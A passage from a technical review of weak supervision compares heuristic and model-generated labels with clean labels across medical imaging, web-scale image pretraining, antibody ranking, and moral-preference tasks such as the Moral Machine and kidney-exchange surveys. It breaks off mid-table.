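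The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because Zhu and colleagues count labels per class while Zhang and colleagues count the total. Ten labels per class would be 770 in total for Banking77, not far from a crossover just above 1,000. On Claude9, a random sample of 200 sentences contains fewer than 20 examples of unfair clauses of all kinds, so clean-only training has two or three examples of each kind. Rules can find more examples of rare classes in the unlabelled text, and a larger archive is especially useful for those classes.

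The comparisons also differ. The figure of ten clean labels per class comes from comparing fine-tuning with a weakly supervised method that uses those labels only for validation. Zhang and colleagues let the weakly supervised method train on clean labels as well, so fine-tuning needs more of them to overtake it.

Better rules move the crossover further. For ChemProt, where the task is to classify how a chemical affects a protein, Zhang and colleagues removed inaccurate rules and changed others to check how far apart the two names are in the text. The accuracy of the merged labels rose from 55% to 63%, while coverage fell from 86% to 81%. The crossover moved from about 800 clean labels to about 1,600 when measured by F1, but the improvement was smaller when measured by accuracy.

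The crossover point does not include the work of writing those rules. The rule writers studied 250 clean examples for most of the tasks, and they had help from a law student for Claude9 and a neuroscience doctoral student for ChemProt. People with that expertise could have spent the time labelling instead. Writing rules is more worthwhile if the rules can be reused. Zhang and colleagues translated Chinese and Japanese voice assistant requests into English and applied existing English rules to them, and the crossovers were still above 1,000.

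### When weak labels start to do harm

The medical imaging paper *From Theory to Decision Rule* derives the crossover from a learning curve. Suppose the error with n clean labels is ε + α × n^(−β), and the error with a very large number of weak labels is ε + δ, where δ is the extra standing bias from the weak labels. The two are equal at

n = (α/δ)^(1/β)

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the crossover is at 100 clean labels when δ = 0.1 and at 400 when δ = 0.05. The formula doesn't include the number of weak labels because it assumes there are already so many that only their systematic errors matter.

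The researchers pooled the clean labels with weak labels from BiomedCLIP, a model trained on medical pictures and their captions, in a single training set. The table shows results for detecting cancer in small images of lymph-node tissue. The score is the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the last column, the researchers replaced BiomedCLIP's labels with true labels, flipping 27% of them at random to match its error rate.

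| Clean labels | Clean only | With 50,000 BiomedCLIP labels | With 50,000 randomly wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.846 | 0.946 |
| 50 | 0.832 | 0.846 | 0.940 |
| 100 | 0.868 | 0.851 | 0.958 |
| 1,000 | 0.936 | 0.857 | 0.958 |
| 5,000 | 0.970 | 0.874 | – |

With 10 clean labels, adding BiomedCLIP's weak labels greatly improves the classifier. With 100 or more, the weak labels make it worse, and adding more of them does more harm. At 5,000 clean labels, adding 1,000 weak ones lowers the score from 0.970 to 0.954, and adding 50,000 lowers it to 0.874. Labels with the same share of random errors still help at 1,000 clean labels, so the harm comes from the pattern of BiomedCLIP's mistakes rather than their number.

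The crossover was between 20 and 50 clean labels for skin lesions and between 250 and 500 for chest X-rays. Crossovers for the 15 individual X-ray classes ranged from 50 to more than 5,000. BiomedCLIP labelled each X-ray only as normal or abnormal, and the researchers used that score for every class. For the class "No Finding", the score ranked healthy patients below sick ones, so the weak labels did harm even with 50 clean labels. Overall, random errors were worse than BiomedCLIP's on these X-rays, because randomly flipping 28% of the labels gives rare diseases more false positives than true ones.

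Weak labels probably do more harm here than in BoxWRENCH because of how the researchers combined them with clean ones. When 50,000 weak labels and 5,000 clean ones share a training set, the weak labels get ten elevenths of the weight. When a model trains on weak labels first and clean ones afterwards, the final updates use only clean labels. Weak labels begin to do harm at the crossover if the two are mixed, but mostly just stop helping there if the model trains on them in sequence.

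The paper suggests a simple check for an engineer who pools the labels. The engineer trains one model on the clean labels and another mostly on weak labels, compares them on clean validation data, and adds the weak labels only if the second model scores higher. On the skin and X-ray datasets, this check was correct in 39 of 42 comparisons, including all 30 in which the weak labels had a statistically significant effect.

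### Rankings of board games

The value of a heuristic label also depends on what the model has to predict. In *Universalizing Weak Supervision*, Shin, Li and colleagues (2021) trained a model to rank board games from the website BoardGameGeek. Their rules ranked the games by simple counts, such as how many people owned, wanted or had commented on a game. The error in the table is the Kendall tau distance, which measures how many pairs of games are in the wrong order.

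| Training data | Ranking error |
|---|---|
| 250 true rankings | 0.192 |
| 500 true rankings | 0.183 |
| 5,000 heuristic rankings | 0.192 |

The 5,000 heuristic rankings were about as good as 250 true ones and somewhat worse than 500, so one true ranking was worth 10 to 20 heuristic ones. The experiment didn't vary the number of heuristic rankings, so it doesn't show whether another 5,000 would have helped.

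Similar rules failed at predicting a game's average rating. Training on 14,422 heuristic labels gave a mean squared error of 0.88, compared with 0.46 for 144 true labels. A plausible reason is that the number of owners can indicate which of two games is rated higher but not by how many points, whereas a few true ratings would also provide the scale.

Shin and colleagues had much better results with films, where their rules were the scores from three other review sites. A model trained on the rankings merged from these scores matched one trained on all the true rankings. Scores from other sites are far closer to the truth than counts of owners, but many engineers have no such source.

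### Dividing a budget

A fixed budget can buy many weak labels or fewer clean ones. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) prices a clean label at $1 and a weak label at $0.10. A small language model, Qwen-1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, produced the weak labels. A larger one, Llama-3 with 8 billion, trained first on weak labels and then on clean ones. The table shows the best way to divide each budget between the two, averaged over three sets of questions about common sense and everyday situations.

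| Budget | Accuracy | Share of labels that are weak |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

With a small budget, the engineer can't afford enough clean labels to improve the model much, so it's better to buy weak ones. Once the model has learned most of what it can from weak labels, the next dollar is better spent on clean ones. At $257, the best mixture is roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 clean ones, which splits the money about equally. With a large enough budget, weak labels are no longer worth buying at all.

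The exact split between weak and clean labels doesn't always matter. At $1,025, a version of the method that chose which items to label cleanly also reached 82%, but with 90% weak labels. Changing the price of weak labels had little effect on the overall pattern. The prices leave out one large expense, the 8,000 clean labels that Mallen and Belrose used to train the small model. A keyword rule needs no such training, though someone still has to write it.

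How the engineer spends the budget for clean labels can also matter. At $257, accuracy rose from 77% to 79% when the clean labels went to the items the model was least certain about after training on weak labels. At $65, adding two weakly labelled examples to each prompt raised accuracy from 70% to 75%. Accuracy typically varied by 1 to 2 points between runs, so the first gain could be due to chance, but the second is clearly larger than this variation.

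Larger pretrained models needed fewer clean labels. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, up to 1,024 clean examples didn't reliably bring out the knowledge stored in the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, but 256 brought out most of the knowledge stored in the 70-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model from 2024, reached 92% accuracy with ten examples, the fewest that OpenAI's training service accepted. Mallen and Belrose therefore found no budget at which weak labels were worth buying for GPT-4o-mini, though they caution that the model's earlier training may have made these questions unusually easy.

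## Measured curves from thousands to billions of examples

Most comparisons of weak and clean labels use one fixed set of weak labels. Measuring the effect of more unlabelled data requires training the same classifier on several amounts of it. Small experiments of this kind have had mixed results. On the OntoNotes task, the end model was still improving at 63,000 items, whereas the label model built on twelve words had stopped improving by 40,000 film reviews. Larger experiments cover medical records, web pages, photographs and proteins.

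### Scans and the reports written about them

A hospital scan usually comes with a doctor's written report. Dunnmon, Ratner and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-Modal Data Programming Enables Rapid Medical Machine Learning*, wrote labelling functions that use the report, then trained an end model whose only input is the scan. Each of their four tasks took about 14 short functions and less than eight hours of a clinician's time. They also had hand labels for the same scans, so they could draw one curve for hand labels and another for labels from the functions.

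| Task | Scans or recordings | Curve with weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal chest X-rays | up to 50,000 | Rises about as fast as with hand labels |
| Abnormal knee X-rays | up to 30,000 | Starts very low, then rises faster |
| Bleeding on head CT scans | up to 4,000 | Almost the same as with hand labels |
| Seizures in brain-wave recordings | up to 30,000 | Rises, but stays further below hand labels |

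When trained on all the data, the weakly supervised models scored on average 1.75 points below models trained on hand labels for the same scans, measured by the area under the ROC curve on a scale of 100. They scored 10.25 points above models trained on a tenth as many hand labels. The value of a weak label varied widely between tasks: 4,000 weak labels were about as good as 4,000 hand labels for the CT scans, while 30,000 were about as good as 3,000 hand labels for the seizures.

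Applying the rules to the reports and giving the end model only the scans probably helps. If a rule misreads a phrase, the end model can learn the mistake only if something in the scans correlates with it. Otherwise an error that is systematic in the text looks random in the images, and training on more scans can average it out.

In *Weak supervision as an efficient approach for automated seizure detection in electroencephalography*, Saab, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) used much worse labels. These came from technicians, students and doctors, who mark possible seizures during routine work. When a specialist checked 112 recordings, only 37% of the marks were right. The researchers trained on up to 25,386 short clips from children and 32,596 from adults, half marked and half from recordings without any marks. As they added clips, scores rose quickly and results varied less between repeated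 training runs. With all the 12-second clips, the area under the curve was 0.91 for children and 0.82 for adults.

Such poor labels can work because most of the errors are seizure-free clips marked as seizures. If every unmarked clip is free of seizures, all the seizure clips are labelled correctly and about 39% of the seizure-free clips are labelled wrongly. As with the pre-ticked form, if the false marks were random, they would shift the cut between the classes without changing the order of the items. The area under the ROC curve depends only on that order, so a learning curve that plots this area can't reveal a misplaced cut.

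The false marks are probably not all random, since the technicians are told to mark anything suspicious, and one of the model's own false alarms was a rhythmic pattern that resembles a seizure. Part of the shortfall comes from the length of the clips rather than the labels. Lengthening the adult clips from 12 to 60 seconds raised the score from 0.82 to 0.94, and adding more 12-second clips would not show the model what happens after the first 12 seconds.

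In *Weakly supervised classification of aortic valve malformations using unlabeled cardiac MRI sequences*, Fries, Varma and colleagues (2019) trained models to detect a rare heart valve malformation. They labelled scans with five rules based on features such as the area and shape of the blood flow. For each rule, at most a quarter of the positive labels were correct. They trained models on 50 to 4,239 weakly labelled scans and compared them with a model trained on 106 scans labelled by experts. The weakly supervised models did better when trained on 1,264 or more scans. With 4,239 scans, the F1 score was 61.4, compared with 37.8 for the model trained on expert labels.

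The model trained on expert labels was easy to beat because its training set had only about six malformed valves. The weakly labelled set had 264 scans with a positive label, which the researchers repeated to balance the classes, so the largest training sets added mostly normal valves. For a rare class, the number of positive examples is often a better measure of dataset size than the total.

### Millions of items at Google

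*Snorkel DryBell* (Bach, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018) tested weak supervision on two of Google's content classifiers. For each classifier, a single engineer wrote labelling rules that drew on keywords, web addresses, existing models and Google's database of facts. The researchers then trained the same type of classifier on increasing numbers of hand-labelled examples to see how many it needed to match the weakly supervised version.

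| | Topic classifier | Product classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling functions | 10 | 8 |
| Unlabelled items | 684,000 | 6,500,000 |
| Hand labels that match them | about 80,000 | about 12,000 |
| Unlabelled items per hand label | about 9 | about 540 |
| Lead of a larger hand-labelled set | 4.6 F1 points (175,000 labels) | 5.1 F1 points (50,000 labels) |

The product classifier had almost ten times as many unlabelled items, but they replaced far fewer hand labels. This would be expected if its weak labels had reached their limit, because adding unlabelled items would then no longer replace more hand labels. But a weak-label curve that was still rising slowly would give the same table. The two tasks also differ in many other ways, and the experiment varied only the number of hand labels.

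Better rules raised F1 substantially on the same archive. When Bach and colleagues dropped the rules that used internal models and databases and kept only the simple pattern rules, F1 fell by 27% on topics and 41% on products.

### Straight lines on a logarithmic axis

Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, used 300 million images that Google had labelled automatically from web signals and user feedback. About 20% of the labels were wrong. The team trained networks on random subsets of 10, 30, 100 and 300 million images, then trained each network further on clean labels for finding objects in photographs. The detection score, which averages precision over different levels of strictness, was 31.9 with 30 million images and 36.8 with 300 million. Scores rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of images,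 with no sign of flattening.

A straight line on such a chart means that each equal gain requires multiplying the data by the same factor. Here a gain of 4.9 points took ten times as many images, or 270 million more. If the line continued, the next 270 million images would add only 1.4 points, and another 4.9 points would take 2.7 billion more images.

The line can't continue forever, because no score can exceed 100%. Under the learning-curve formula, with its standing bias and exponent g, each tenfold increase in data brings 10^(−g) times the gain of the one before:

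| Shape of the curve | Gain from each tenfold increase, compared with the last |
|---|---|
| Straight line against log n | 100% |
| 1/n^0.1 | 79% |
| 1/√n | 32% |
| 1/n | 10% |

A slow power law can look straight over a tenfold or thirtyfold increase in data. A straight line shows that the exponent is small over that range, but not where the curve will end.

Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining*, covered a much wider range, from 3.5 million to 3.5 billion Instagram photographs with hashtags as labels. Some tags, such as #repost, do not describe the picture at all (*Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models*, 2022), and most pictures lack many tags that would fit. Mahajan and colleagues froze each trained network and fitted only a linear classifier on clean labels from ImageNet. Accuracy again rose almost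 in a straight line against log n, until the curve began to flatten between 1 billion and 3.5 billion images. On the standard 1,000 ImageNet classes, the flattening is partly a ceiling effect, but it also appeared on versions with 5,000 and 9,000 classes, where accuracy was not close to its maximum.

At this size, the choice of hashtags mattered more than random errors in them. When Mahajan and colleagues replaced a quarter of the hashtags in a billion-image set with random ones, accuracy fell by only about 2 points. For the 1,000 ImageNet classes, 1,500 tags that matched those classes gave better results than 17,000 general ones, even with half as many images. For recognising bird species, the small set of tags was better up to about 100 million images and the large set was better beyond that. Researchers who compared the two sets on only 10 million images would therefore have chosen the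 wrong one for training on more than 100 million.

### Data, model size and training length

When a larger dataset also gets more training, as it often does, the curve shows the effect of both. Sun and colleagues trained for four passes over each subset, so the networks with ten times as many images also trained for ten times as many steps. With all 300 million images, the detection score rose from 35.0 after 1.3 passes to 36.8 after four, a gain of 1.8 points from longer training alone.

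Model size also affects how much extra data helps. In the Instagram experiments, larger networks had steeper curves, and in object detection the smallest network gained little or nothing from the larger datasets. A large network may therefore keep improving with more data after a small one has levelled off. Sun and colleagues suggest this as one reason why performance levelled off at 100 million images in an earlier experiment with Flickr photographs.

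In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025), Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues varied the amount of data while keeping the amount of training fixed. They collected 100 billion images from the web, with the page title and the image's text description as labels, and drew random subsets of 1 billion and 10 billion. Every model processed 100 billion examples, which took one pass over the full set and a hundred passes over the smallest subset.

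| Experiment | Different images | Images processed in training |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 10 million to 300 million | 40 million to 1.2 billion |
| Mahajan and colleagues | 3.5 million to 3.5 billion | roughly 150 million to 7 billion |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 billion to 100 billion | 100 billion at every size |

### One hundred billion images

When training length is fixed, how much new images help depends heavily on the test. The table shows error rates for the largest model. The last column gives the gain from the second tenfold increase as a share of the gain from the first.

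| Test | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion | Second gain / first gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes | 29.6% | 25.6% | 24.9% | 18% |
| Breeds of cats and dogs | 10.3% | 7.5% | 7.2% | 11% |
| Matching photographs to captions (COCO) | 48.6% | 42.0% | 42.5% | none |
| Bird species | 41.6% | 39.1% | 36.3% | 112% |
| Country of a photograph (GeoDE) | 56.9% | 50.2% | 47.6% | 39% |
| Origin of household photographs (Dollar Street) | 64.6% | 59.1% | 53.7% | 98% |

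On ImageNet, the curve has nearly flattened, but on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household items from around the world, performance still improves linearly with log n. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between 10 billion and 100 billion images across the standard tests as a whole, which mostly reflect Western content, but they found a significant improvement on the tests of cultural diversity. Not every standard test levelled off, though. Bird species classification kept improving, and the error on Caltech 101 rose from 6.0% to 8.9%.

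Rare content explains much of this. The languages that the researchers class as low-resource each make up between 0.001% and 0.267% of the data. A language at the bottom of that range has about 10,000 examples in the smallest dataset and a million in the largest. Performance on it is still improving quickly with more data long after performance on common content has levelled off. Such gains barely change an average score. If a group makes up 1% of a test set, a 20-point improvement for that group raises the overall score by 0.2 points, which is less than the sampling error of most test sets.

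Raising the share of seven low-resource languages to 1% each improved results for those languages and on the cultural tests, with little loss for other languages. But the common practice of filtering images for quality with CLIP, an existing image-text model, reduced cultural diversity. Collecting more data didn't undo the effect, because the filter systematically removes the same kinds of picture from an archive of any size.

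Gains from more data also shrank when other models used the trained image networks. Wang and colleagues built the networks into PaliGemma, which answers questions about pictures. PaliGemma's average score was 73.6 with a frozen network trained on 1 billion images, 72.7 with one trained on 10 billion and 73.9 with one trained on 100 billion.

### Four million antibodies

A weak label can also come from comparing two items. Sun, Babaie and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-based Antibody Expression Ranking*, wanted to rank antibodies by how much of each a cell culture would produce. They had measurements for only 1,254 antibodies, but also had 4.2 million sequences from immunised alpacas, llamas and related animals. More than 90% of such antibodies can be produced, so the researchers assumed that each one would rank above an antibody with a measured yield of zero. Each weak label is a pair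 ranked on this assumption.

One antibody study varied the number of animal sequences in its training pairs from 1,000 to 4.2 million and kept the balance between weak pairs and measured pairs constant. The model was scored on how well it separated antibodies that can be produced from those that can't and how well it ranked them by yield. This combined score generally rose across the whole range. The rise was steady if the model had first learned to fill in missing parts of the animal sequences, and uneven if it hadn't.

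The end points show that this first step matters a great deal.

| Training | Separating | Ranking | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured antibodies only | 32.8 | 35.1 | 33.9 |
| With weak pairs, no earlier training on the sequences | 26.7 | 33.8 | 30.0 |
| With weak pairs, after training on the sequences | 43.7 | 46.3 | 45.0 |

The weak pairs alone did no better than the measurements alone. They helped only after the model had trained on the same 4.2 million sequences without labels. The steadier curve starts from that trained model, so it doesn't show the full effect of the unlabelled data. The test set has only about 125 antibodies, so small differences in the table mean little, but the last row's lead is large.

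The number of pairs also overstates the variety of the labels. Only 335 measured antibodies had no yield, and about 270 of those would be in the training set. Millions of higher-ranked antibodies are therefore paired with the same few hundred lower-ranked ones, much as thousands of normal valves were set against 264 malformed ones. The weak pairs can also outweigh the measurements during training. In a separate test, the ranking score was 40.5 when weak pairs made up 75% of the training steps, but 12.2 when they made up 99.7%.

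### How the curves compare with the predicted rates

The data programming theorem predicts that excess error falls like 1/√n, where n is the number of distinct weakly labelled items. Chen and colleagues derived a rate of 1/n for a label model whose assumptions hold. None of these experiments tests either prediction by fitting an exponent to error as n grows while the rules, the model and the training length stay fixed.

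Dunnmon and colleagues come closest in design. They take the similar slopes of the two chest X-ray curves as agreement with the theory, which says that weak and hand labels should give the same rate. But the slopes would also be similar if the errors both fell as 1/n or both as 1/n^0.25. Saab and colleagues describe their rising curves as consistent with earlier work on weak supervision but don't estimate a rate. The two photograph studies from 2017 and 2018 describe their curves as logarithmic, which corresponds to an exponent near zero, much slower than either prediction.

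Wang and colleagues fit exponents separately for each dataset, so the horizontal axis of their curves appears to be the number of examples processed. For the full 100 billion, the model sees each example once, so this is also the number of different examples. The largest model's fitted exponents range from 0.11 to 0.80 over 21 tests, with a median of 0.44. The median is close to the 0.5 of 1/√n, but the exponents vary too much to support a single law, and training length grows with the data here too.

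The fitted limits, which are the errors predicted after endless training, are more informative than the exponents. On ImageNet, the limit for 1 billion images is 26.7%, but the model trained on 10 billion had already reached 25.6%. On Dollar Street, the limit for 10 billion images is 56.4%, but the model trained on 100 billion had already reached 53.7%. If the fits are right, repeating the same images can't lower the error as far as adding new ones can.

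The last column of the table for 100 billion images gives a rough estimate of the exponent at a fixed training length. The ratio of 18% on ImageNet corresponds to an exponent of about 0.75, between the two predictions. The exponent is about 0.4 for GeoDE and about 0.01 for Dollar Street. But these estimates use only three dataset sizes. The learning-curve formula has three unknowns, so it will perfectly fit any three scores that fall by shrinking amounts, and testing it takes at least a fourth size.

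The theorems bound a classifier's loss on the task that its weak labels describe, whereas the hashtag and web-image experiments mostly measure how useful the learned features are for another task, often with a fixed number of clean labels. When that number is fixed, as in the bound by Robinson and colleagues, a curve can flatten because there are too few clean labels, even if more weakly labelled data would still improve the features.

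## Moral choices learned from rules of thumb: a worked case

Nobody can check which of two patients ought to get a kidney the way a specialist can check whether a scan shows a bleed, so researchers usually score a classifier by how often it agrees with the people they surveyed. Steed and Williams (2020), in *Heuristic-Based Weak Learning for Automated Decision-Making*, applied weak supervision to two tasks of this kind. They wanted people affected by an algorithm to have a say in its design without having to label thousands of examples.

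### Asking for rules instead of answers

Surveys of moral preferences usually show people two outcomes at a time and ask which is better. Steed and Williams propose asking for the rules behind the choices, in five steps:

1. Each participant states a few rules in plain language or pseudo-code and, if possible, ranks them.
2. A programmer turns each rule into a labelling function and checks with the participant that it expresses what they meant.
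3. The functions vote on a large set of paired outcomes.
4. A majority vote or a label model merges the votes into one label per pair. If many participants gave the same rule, its popularity can determine its weight.
5. A classifier learns from the merged labels, and a held-out test set measures its accuracy.

In the experiments, Steed and Williams wrote the rules themselves, based on two existing surveys, instead of taking participants through the first two steps. They used the answers from the same surveys for testing. They merged the votes by majority and broke ties with weights from a label model. The end model was a random forest that combined the predictions of 100 decision trees. In both tasks the two answers are equally common, so guessing scores 50%.

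### Sixteen rules for a self-driving car

On the Moral Machine website, visitors decide whether a self-driving car with failed brakes should stay on course or swerve, which determines who dies. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. A session has 13 dilemmas, with characters such as a girl, a doctor, a criminal or a dog. Steed and Williams used only complete sessions, which left 1.54 million decisions by 51,211 respondents. They described each outcome by how many characters of each kind, such as young, pregnant or law-abiding, it would save.

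Steed and Williams wrote 16 rules, one for each statistically significant preference in the survey. Examples are "save doctors" and "do not hit the pedestrians if they are crossing legally". The slides for their workshop talk give the number of rules as 15 and include the code for one. That rule counts the humans saved by swerving and by staying on course, and votes for whichever saves more.

The forests trained on 424,419 dilemmas. The test set had another 106,105.

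| Model | Agreement with respondents |
|---|---|
| Forest trained on the rules' labels | 66.8% |
| Same forest trained on respondents' answers | 69.8% |
| Earlier statistical model | about 75% |

The two forests differ only in their labels, and each score has a standard error of about 0.14 points, so the 3-point gap shows that using the rules worsens performance.

The 75% is harder to compare. It comes from *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018), whose model gives each respondent a personal set of moral weights and assumes that people in the same group have similar ones. It learns from each respondent's first eight answers and predicts the other five. The forests have no information about the respondent, so they have to give everyone the same answer to the same dilemma. But Kim and colleagues' model had at most 1,024 answers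 to learn from, eight from each of 128 respondents.

### How much human labelling went into the car rules

Steed and Williams describe their approach as requiring "little to no manual labeling". The forest learned without seeing any respondent's answer, but the rules were based on millions of such answers. Awad and colleagues found that the probability of being spared was 49 points higher for young characters than for old ones, so roughly 75% of respondents spare the young in a dilemma that sets them against the old. The survey had already measured approximately how accurate a "save the young" rule would be, and had shown which rules were worth writing.

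Steed and Williams also debugged the rules on held-out answers. They justify their procedure by assuming that respondents would have stated rules that match their choices if asked. That may well be true, but the car experiment can't test it, because nobody asked the respondents for their rules.

### What the car curve counts

The learning curves plot agreement against the number of respondents, with 50 random samples at each size. Each added respondent gives the supervised forest 13 more labelled dilemmas, while the forest trained on the rules' labels gets the same dilemmas without the respondent's answers, because the rules supply the labels. Any improvement in that second forest with more respondents must therefore come from more unlabelled data, apart from small changes in how the label model breaks ties.

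For this forest, the amount of data is better counted in dilemmas than in respondents, because a program generates the dilemmas and an engineer could produce millions more without recruiting anyone. A curve showing the effect of more dilemmas would keep the rules fixed and continue well past 424,419 dilemmas. It would also show whether the 3-point gap to the supervised forest shrinks or is mostly bias that more data would not remove.

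The gap may also understate how much performance is lost by training on the rules' labels instead of respondents' answers. Steed and Williams let their trees grow to any depth, so a tree can fit individual answers, including those of respondents in the minority. The rules' labels contain no such disagreement. The supervised forest may therefore have learned less from the answers than another method would have.

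In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) report results that suggest the same conclusion. They trained several models on up to 15.2 million Moral Machine decisions, using only dilemmas in which all the potential victims are pedestrians.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally | 63.0% |
| A value for each type of character | 71.9% |
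| Both | 75.6% |
| Both, with further principles and combinations of them | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

The model in the third row is close to a weighted vote of simple rules. Respondents' answers determine all 22 of its weights. It did well on small samples and hardly improved on larger ones. The neural network did badly on small samples but kept improving as they grew, and eventually overtook it. Agrawal and colleagues then studied the dilemmas on which the two models disagreed most and added principles by hand, such as saving humans before animals regardless of who is crossing illegally. After four rounds the simple model had caught up, so most of what the network had learned from the larger samples could also be written as rules.

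Dilemmas involving passengers may be harder, so 75.6% isn't directly comparable with 69.8%. Still, the comparison suggests that the 16 car rules mainly lacked good weights. In a simple majority vote, the strong preference for saving the young counts no more than the weak one for saving women. Steed and Williams didn't try weighting the car rules by popularity, because the Moral Machine data didn't include respondents' own rules.

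An engineer might use a language model instead of rules to label the data. According to *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (2026), bin Ahmad and Takemoto tested 52 language models on Moral Machine scenarios in 2025 and found that the larger ones matched human respondents' overall preferences more closely.

### Three rules for allocating a kidney

Researchers did ask for rules in the second survey. In a kidney exchange, patients swap donors when their own willing donors are incompatible with them, and an algorithm decides the matches. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, wanted to use public preferences to break ties between equally large sets of matches. They first asked 100 people which patient characteristics should count. The most common answers were age, health habits such as drinking,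 and general health.

The researchers then asked 289 people to choose between fictional patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and either had skin cancer in remission or had no other major health problem. Three features with two values each give 8 profiles, which form 28 pairs. Every respondent judged all 28 pairs, giving 8,092 answers in total, and then explained their strategy.

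Steed and Williams took three rules from these explanations: choose the younger patient, choose the one who drinks less, and choose the one with no other health problem. They report accuracies of 83.2%, 78.8% and 61.0%, respectively.

| Model | Agreement with respondents |
|---|---|
| Rules with equal votes | 81.1% |
| Rules weighted by popularity | 85.6% |
| Score for each profile, estimated from the answers | 85.8% |
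| Forest trained on the answers | 86.0% |

Unlabelled data can't explain the improvement from 81.1% to 85.6%, because the first respondent supplies all 28 comparisons and each later respondent repeats them. An archive of a million kidney decisions described by these three features would add no new comparisons either.

### The 28 comparisons

Each rule's vote depends only on how the two patients differ. The last column uses the counts for all 289 respondents published in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Incorporate Human Values* (Freedman, 2017), an undergraduate thesis on the same survey.

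| Difference between the patients | Comparisons | Votes | Respondents who sided with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 12 | 1 to 0 | 92.8% |
| Two features, both favouring the same patient | 6 | 2 to 0 | 94.7% |
| Three features, all favouring the same patient | 1 | 3 to 0 | 95.2% |
| Two features, favouring different patients | 6 | 1 to 1 | tie |
| Three features, favouring different patients | 3 | 2 to 1 | 69.1% |

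At least one rule votes on each of the 28 comparisons, and the rules don't conflict on 19 of them. Weights can't change the labels for those 19, so they matter only for the remaining nine.

To find the weights, Steed and Williams sorted the explanations by hand into rankings of the three rules and their opposites, leaving out 35 respondents whose explanations were missing or didn't fit. They then computed each rule's average Borda count, which rises as people rank the rule higher. Choosing the younger patient scored 3.42, choosing the one who drinks less scored 2.71, and choosing the one with no other health problem scored 2.10. None of the opposite rules, such as choosing the older patient, scored above 0.19.

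Each rule's weight is its score scaled to between 0 and 1, which gives 1.00, 0.79 and 0.61. These weights are the same to two decimals whether one divides by the highest score or first subtracts the lowest of the six scores. In the table, patient A is the patient most respondents chose, and "light" and "heavy" refer to drinking.

| Patient A | Patient B | Weight for A | Weight for B | Chose A | Chose B |
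|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| young, heavy, healthy | old, light, healthy | 1.00 | 0.79 | 180 | 109 |
| young, heavy, cancer | old, light, cancer | 1.00 | 0.79 | 183 | 106 |
| young, light, cancer | old, light, healthy | 1.00 | 0.61 | 230 | 59 |
| young, heavy, cancer | old, heavy, healthy | 1.00 | 0.61 | 222 | 67 |
| young, light, cancer | young, heavy, healthy | 0.79 | 0.61 | 201 | 88 |
| old, light, cancer | old, heavy, healthy | 0.79 | 0.61 | 199 | 90 |
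| young, light, cancer | old, heavy, healthy | 1.79 | 0.61 | 264 | 25 |
| young, heavy, healthy | old, light, cancer | 1.61 | 0.79 | 197 | 92 |
| young, heavy, cancer | old, light, healthy | 1.00 | 1.40 | 151 | 138 |

In each of the first six rows, equal votes give a tie, which the weights break in favour of the patient most respondents chose. In the last three rows, the weights don't change the result, because any two rules together outweigh the third. This gives the wrong answer in the final row, where respondents slightly preferred the young patient with both disadvantages, but the age rule would have needed a score above 4.81 to outweigh the other two.

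If a coin toss settles the six ties, the rules agree with 6,603 of the 8,092 answers (81.6%). With the popularity weights, they agree with 6,951 (85.9%). These figures are close to the reported 81.1% and 85.6%, so settling the six ties correctly accounts for essentially all of the gain.

### Why the label model couldn't break the ties

In the version with equal votes, a label model was supposed to break the ties by estimating which rules are more accurate, but it could not do so because any two of the rules agree on exactly four of the eight comparisons on which both vote. If their errors were independent, rules as accurate as the age and drinking rules would agree on about two thirds of the comparisons they share. But the survey pairs every profile with every other, so knowing which patient is younger doesn't help predict which one drinks less. All three average products are therefore zero,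 and the triplet formula would divide zero by zero.

Adding more respondents doesn't help, because they repeat the same comparisons in the same proportions. If the sample is slightly unbalanced, the label model may rank the rules by chance. Depending on the order, agreement would range from 77.3%, with health first and age last, to 85.9%, with the order that respondents gave. The average over all six orders is 81.6%, the same as for a coin toss.

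The missing information was the order of three rules. Respondents supplied it in words, so the weighted version still depends on human input and on someone sorting the explanations. Respondents also gave their explanations after making the 28 choices, and the instructions had told them beforehand that they would be asked for their reasons. Their stated rules may therefore fit their choices better than the rules that the proposed workflow would collect in advance.

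### What more respondents add

A classifier that gives everyone the same answer can't do much better than 86%. Choosing the more popular patient in all 28 comparisons matches 6,964 answers, or 86.1%, and the rest come from people who disagreed with the majority. This result doesn't show whether the majority's choice is the right target. Later work models the disagreement. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) estimates a range of preferences from the same survey instead of a single set of scores. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) fits a separate model to each person. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tests language models on such dilemmas and adds an option for indecision, such as flipping a coin, which this survey didn't offer.

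For the supervised forest, more respondents bring the majority answer to each comparison into focus. Freedman's counts are enough to calculate how quickly this happens for a simple table that stores the majority answer of a random group:

| Respondents in the group | Answers | Expected agreement |
|---|---|---|
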